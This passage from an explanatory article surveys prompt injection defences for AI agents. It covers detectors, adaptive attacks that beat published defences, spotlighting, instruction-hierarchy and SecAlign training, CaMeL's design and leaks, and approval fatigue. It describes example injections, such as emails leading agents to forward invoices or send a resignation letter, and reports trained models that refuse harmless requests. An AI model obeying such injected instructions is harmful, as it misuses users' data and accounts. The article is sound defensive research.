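Even a detector with excellent training data would make some mistakes, because the same request can be legitimate from one sender and an attack from another. If the same sentence appears in 1,000 legitimate emails and one attack, a detector that reads only the sentence has to flag all 1,001 or none.

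According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of manipulation fraudsters use on people. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, an email that read like a routine follow-up about staff records and worked in 50% of tests with a particular user request. OpenAI says detectors placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch these attacks, because detecting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

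Ordinary tools also return instructions that the agent should follow. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which replies with advice to use the active voice. A detector that treats every instruction as an attack would block the help the user asked for. *AlignSentinel* therefore sorts texts into three groups: those with instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, or no relevant instructions.

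Jia and colleagues' detector is a classifier that learns each group's typical patterns of attention between a tool output and the user's request. They report that it outperformed earlier detectors on a benchmark they wrote with the help of GPT-4o. Separating supportive instructions from ordinary information also made the detector better at finding hostile instructions, because the two kinds of instruction can use similar words. Like the activation-based methods described earlier, the detector needs access to the main model's internals.

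Liu tried a simpler way to add context, giving two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the user's request with each tool output. The models judged whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Qwen caught 57% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 54% of those in τ-bench. Llama caught 55% in AgentDojo and 78% in τ-bench. Llama can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks, since its training data ended six months before the benchmark's release.

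Both models did much better than most of the older detectors on AgentDojo but worse than Horizon-Labs's, which is far smaller. On BIPIA they caught only 15% and 8% of attacks. Many BIPIA attacks change the assistant's answer rather than make it take an action, and Liu's question to the models was mainly about actions and tasks. Qwen caught 69% of one of BIPIA's two kinds of code attack and 61% of the other, but only 1% of the attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's question. Liu used only one version of the question, and the models might have caught more with another.

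Sheltron performed worse when given the user's request. Its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and its false-positive rate on τ-bench at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron can accept the request as input, but its developers don't document this, and the model may not have learned to use it.

### Attackers who adapt

Liu's comparison used only attacks from public benchmarks, and nobody adapted them to evade a particular detector, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference an adaptive attacker makes. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences. For most of these, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero.

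The table shows their results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack is one of the benchmark's standard templates. The last column counts the attempts needed for a first success and leaves out scenarios where the adaptive attack never succeeded.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts |
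|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Google's Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The other five defences did no better. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. Attacks succeeded in every test against StruQ, which also relies on training, and against DataSentinel. They also succeeded 96–98% of the time against RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds a protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model to resist jailbreaks.

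Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attack a generous limit of 800 attempts per scenario and access to the detectors' scores, which a criminal usually wouldn't have. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both methods covered, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, and in all 29 at least one participant succeeded. A defence that withstands automated attacks may still fail against people.

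A later study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), gave attackers less information and found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Its attackers could observe only the results of their attempts. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign were among the strongest defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because the model was vulnerable in them, so the adaptive rates don't describe an average task.

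Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers should test a defence against attackers who know how it works and try hard to break it, rather than rely on a fixed list of attacks. Passing even a strong test doesn't prove that a defence is secure. They also recommend that researchers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try.

### What an imperfect detector still stops

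A common reply is that most real attackers aren't experts, so a detector can stop the simple attacks and make the others harder. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can stop simple attacks, and describe detectors as useful but limited. Data from Khodayari and colleagues also supports this point, since about 99% of the injections they found on websites directly tried to override the AI system's task, which is the kind of attack Prompt Guard 2 is designed to catch.

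Liu's results also support the reply for some detectors. Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half the attacks on each agent benchmark and would have stopped at most 3.1% of harmless tasks. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped more than two-thirds of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, so few users would keep using it.

Nasr and colleagues' results are less encouraging, even for the fixed attack. PIGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to zero, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Prompt Guard left the agent nearly as useful but reduced the attack's success rate only to 26%. Liu's much higher detection rate for Prompt Guard 2 may be due to a different threshold and a wider choice of attack wordings.

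Detectors made attacks harder, but not by much. PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, and the other four detectors in the table raised it to between 20 and 30. Software can make that many attempts cheaply, especially if the attacker can practise in private. Google expects attacks to become even cheaper as criminals automate their work with agents.

Choosing a more resistant model achieved about as much as adding the best detector. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the fixed attack had a success rate of 0% and the adaptive attack 75%, with a median of 58 attempts. These figures are close to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, but GPT-5 Mini still completed 72% of harmless tasks. Adding PIGuard to GPT-5 Mini lowered the adaptive attack's success rate to 49%, but also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 54%.

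A detector's value therefore depends on how often the model it protects obeys injections. In the example of 10,000 tool outputs with 10 injections, suppose the model obeys 8% of the injections it reads, the highest rate among the small models that Khodayari and colleagues tested on plain text. The detector would then raise about 150 false alarms for each hijacking it prevented. If the model obeys only 0.2%, the rate for a single attack on Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark, that number rises to about 6,000. Both estimates assume that the detector catches 82% of the attacks that would have worked, which is probably optimistic, since an attack subtle enough to work on a strong model may also be harder to detect.

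## Defences that do not depend on detecting the attack

An application can also protect its user without detecting attacks, by treating every email and web page as suspect and limiting what any of them can make the model do. Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Marking outside text and training the model are probabilistic defences, while restricting what an agent can do may be deterministic.

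### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, the optional feature of Microsoft's document screen, alters outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's words. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

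Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so "see you at noon" becomes "see^you^at^noon". Encoding converts the document into a format such as Base64, which a capable model can read without a separate decoder.

Hines and colleagues tested these on 1,000 documents containing instructions to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, more than half the attacks worked. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the success rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

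Delimiting is the weakest version because an attacker who knows the symbols can imitate them, so Microsoft now randomises them. Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced it badly because the model made decoding mistakes, though GPT-4 performed adequately on encoded text in most of the tests.

Hines and colleagues think the marks work by constantly reminding the model where the text came from. But in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google inserted marks every eight characters in emails and found that they worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of trigger phrases, which made the model less likely to act on those phrases. If so, datamarking may help less against an email that persuades the model without trigger phrases. In the adaptive tests described earlier, attackers beat Spotlighting 99% of the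 time.

Microsoft uses the encoding version in Foundry, where it is in preview and off by default. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so documents use more tokens and cost more to process. A large document may no longer fit in the model's input. The model also occasionally mentions that the document was in Base64, which would confuse a user who sent an ordinary file.

Spotlighting leaves the attack in the model's context and doesn't alert anyone to it. A detector that scans the original text can remove some attacks before the model reads them and alert the company.

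### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can instead train the model to give some sources more authority than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for $1.

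For the first kind of case, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, spread them across the levels, and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the top level. For hostile instructions, the model learned to give the answer it would have given without them. Another model, rewarded for confusing the one being trained, wrote injections into search results for this training.

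The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant even to types of attack that weren't in its training data, including jailbreaks, where resistance improved by more than 30%. But the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues also trained it to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool output, which is a problem for a user who wants an agent to work through an online to-do list.

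Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, wrote the ranking as a formal rule. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting down from the system. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any response remains, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model ignores the request because no response can satisfy both instructions. It can still answer in Spanish when the user asks, since that doesn't conflict with the system prompt. But if the model ignored only conflicting instructions, a stranger's email could add a task that nobody had forbidden, such as forwarding a file when the agent was asked to summarise an inbox. Wallace and colleagues avoid this by telling the model to ignore unrelated instructions too.

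Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on easy tasks that ordinary code could grade, while an attacking model searched for messages that would make it break the rules. They included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Against people who adapted their attacks, the model followed the higher-ranking instructions in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8%. In ordinary chat, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

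### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) takes instructions and data as two separate inputs and marks each with reserved tokens. Software deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an email supplied as data can't contain the real marker for a new instruction. The model still reads both parts as one sequence, so it has to learn which part to obey. At least half the training examples were ordinary. The others had a second instruction in the data, and the model was trained to ignore it.

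On Llama-7B, StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack to 1% or less with almost no loss of quality. It cut the success rate of attacks that another language model wrote for each task from 97% to 9%. But GCG, the gradient search behind adversarial suffixes, still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to what the training leaves out. StruQ makes the right answer more probable, but a model can write so many different texts that this does little to make one particular wrong answer less probable. SecAlign trains on both. For each input *x*, the good answer *y*₊ responds to the user and the bad answer *y*₋ responds to the injection. The loss is

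L = −log σ(β [log(π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)) − log(π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). The constant β is 0.1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the bad answer's log-probability by 50 and leaves the good answer alone, the loss falls to 0.007.

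The strongest automated attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. These attacks only had to make the model print one word, and the tests didn't involve agents.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that SecAlign badly damaged larger models' ability to work as agents. The training data always had the injected instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's request, and the model gave an empty reply. Putting about half the injections at the beginning of the data fixed the problem. The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Both trained versions learned from the original model's own answers, which damaged its abilities less than learning from another model's answers did.

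| Position of injections in training | AgentDojo tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No training against injections | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Always at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
| At the beginning or the end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The perfect security score in the second row means little because an agent that rarely does anything is easy to protect. The 1.9% in the third row comes from fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacks described earlier raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign to 96%.

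Training a model to resist attacks doesn't guarantee that it will resist the next one, but it adds no overhead when the model runs. A model that ignores an injection without reporting it leaves no record of the attempt, whereas a detector can record it. David C recommends logging inputs, outputs and failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may reveal the attack.

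### How CaMeL handles one email task

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is designed on the assumption that an injection will sometimes fool a model, so it prevents the fooled model from choosing actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, a planner that has tools but never reads outside text, and a reader without tools that handles that text.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and ordinary software runs the program.

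| Step | What happens | Label or check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The planner reads the request and writes the program | No outside text has entered yet |
| Fetch | The software gets the latest email | The email gets an "untrusted" label |
| Read | The reader extracts Bob's address | The address inherits the email's label |
| Send | The software prepares the reminder | The policy requires a trusted recipient or the user's approval |

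If the email also contains an instruction for assistants to forward every invoice, the system doesn't follow it. The planner never receives the email, the reader can't call tools, and the program has no step for forwarding invoices.

A subtler email might make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder there, because the plan was intact and only a value in it had changed. CaMeL's software labels the address as coming from an email, so it checks whether the user already trusts that address and, if not, asks before sending. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policies behind such checks as short Python functions. Each one checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

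The guarantee covers only what the plan and the policies control. If the email makes the reader return the address of another trusted colleague, the policy in this example will let the reminder go to the wrong person. If the user wants a summary, the email can still make the summary false. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output and trust in the user's first prompt among the gaps in the design. A detector is useful for both, since it can flag an email before the reader summarises it and scan text that a user has pasted into the request.

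Researchers are also working out what such a guarantee should cover. An agent might be instructed to share its user's free times with anyone who writes to it, so a stranger can learn them without an attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore defines security relative to a reference version of the agent. An agent that fixes its plan in advance counts as secure if an injection reveals nothing about the user's data that the attacker couldn't also learn from the reference version.

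### What CaMeL costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and completed about as many tasks as before. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on the benchmark's banking tasks. Those checks stop an attacker from changing a recipient, so an operator who turns them off to get more work done loses CaMeL's main advance over the two-model design.

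The planner also has to write its program before any tool returns data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that an ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, whereas CaMeL needs a description of the format in advance. To test CaMeL on two benchmarks, the researchers had to add these descriptions themselves, which they consider a modest, one-time job.

Some tasks are harder to plan, such as when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests. The agent's actions then depend on the email's content, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who accept this limit. Their patterns protect agents by deliberately making them unable to solve arbitrary tasks.

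An agent that operates a computer through screenshots can't predict what will be on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes a program with branches for different situations, and a separate model reads the screenshots. An attacker who controls part of the screen might still influence which branch the program takes. The system therefore checks the reading model's answers as the program runs and stops if they suggest an attack, so this design still includes a detector.

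Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's labels. For example, a program might change a variable only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and CaMeL still labels it public, so the program can send it out. But the unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. Another leak comes from the software that retries a blocked program. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal one yes-or-no fact about secret data, and repeated retries could reveal the rest.

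One defence tracks labels through every operation, and its security properties have been proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On the banking tasks, an agent built this way was about as useful as CaMeL without policy checks, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

### Least privilege and confirmation

A company can limit what a hijacked agent can do without a new architecture by applying the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. For language models, David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails a company can't open its files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to open them while it reads the stranger's email.

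Microsoft lets companies exclude sensitive files from what its Copilot assistant can summarise. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer's software caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises people who use its browser agent to keep it logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require them. It also advises them to make specific requests instead of broad ones like asking the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed.

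An application can ask the user to approve actions that an agent needs but could misuse. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. OpenAI's Safe Url feature checks whether an agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

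Frequent approval requests train people to click "yes". Claude Code's users approved 93% of them before auto mode was introduced. Willison points out that even experts get careless, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. CaMeL has the same weakness, because each unfamiliar address can lead to another approval request. If the user approves the attacker's address out of habit, the data is sent to the attacker even though the policy worked as designed.

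A detector can reduce the number of times an application asks the user for approval. The application could let routine actions through and ask only when the detector finds something odd in the text behind an action. It could also show the detector's warning next to the request. The user's protection then depends on the detector again, so actions that could do serious damage should need approval whether or not the detector flags anything.

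### The dispute over a permanent solution

In December 2025, two organisations, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that prompt injection may never be eliminated. Writing for the Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges, and David C thinks programmers can't fix this flaw in language models as they can in ordinary software. He therefore advises companies to limit the damage an attack can do, and says they may need to do the job without a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which caused about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare.

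OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, comparing prompt injection to scams, which people will always find ways to run. It had trained an automated attacker that tried each injection on a simulated copy of the browser agent, read the copy's reasoning and revised the attack. One of these attacks, an email, made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, but expects attackers to keep adapting.

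Supporters of architectural defences object to relying on this cycle. Willison argues that a defence that stops 99% of attacks fails as security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Garby and colleagues describe inspecting text for attacks as an arms race that guarantees nothing. A system like CaMeL can rule out whole kinds of attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. But its developers say that prompt injection isn't fully solved, since someone has to write and maintain the policies and users have to answer the questions. Any guarantee also depends on correct software, as the leaks in CaMeL's labels show.

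The case for better training is that a small enough risk may be acceptable, as it is with human employees. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it expects an intelligent enough model to resist manipulation better than a person. Newer results give this view more support than it had in 2025. Single attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time in the Gray Swan benchmark, and none succeeded in Anthropic's browser test with auto mode. An agent that can read any page and choose its own next step is also far more useful than one that must plan everything in advance.

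Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by "solved". A 0.2% success rate may be fine for an assistant that sorts newsletters, because a hijacking would do little harm and the user could undo it. It may be far too high for an agent that can empty a bank account, especially if an attacker can send a thousand emails. A fixed limit on that agent's payments still applies when an email has fooled the model, and enforcing the limit doesn't require detecting that email.
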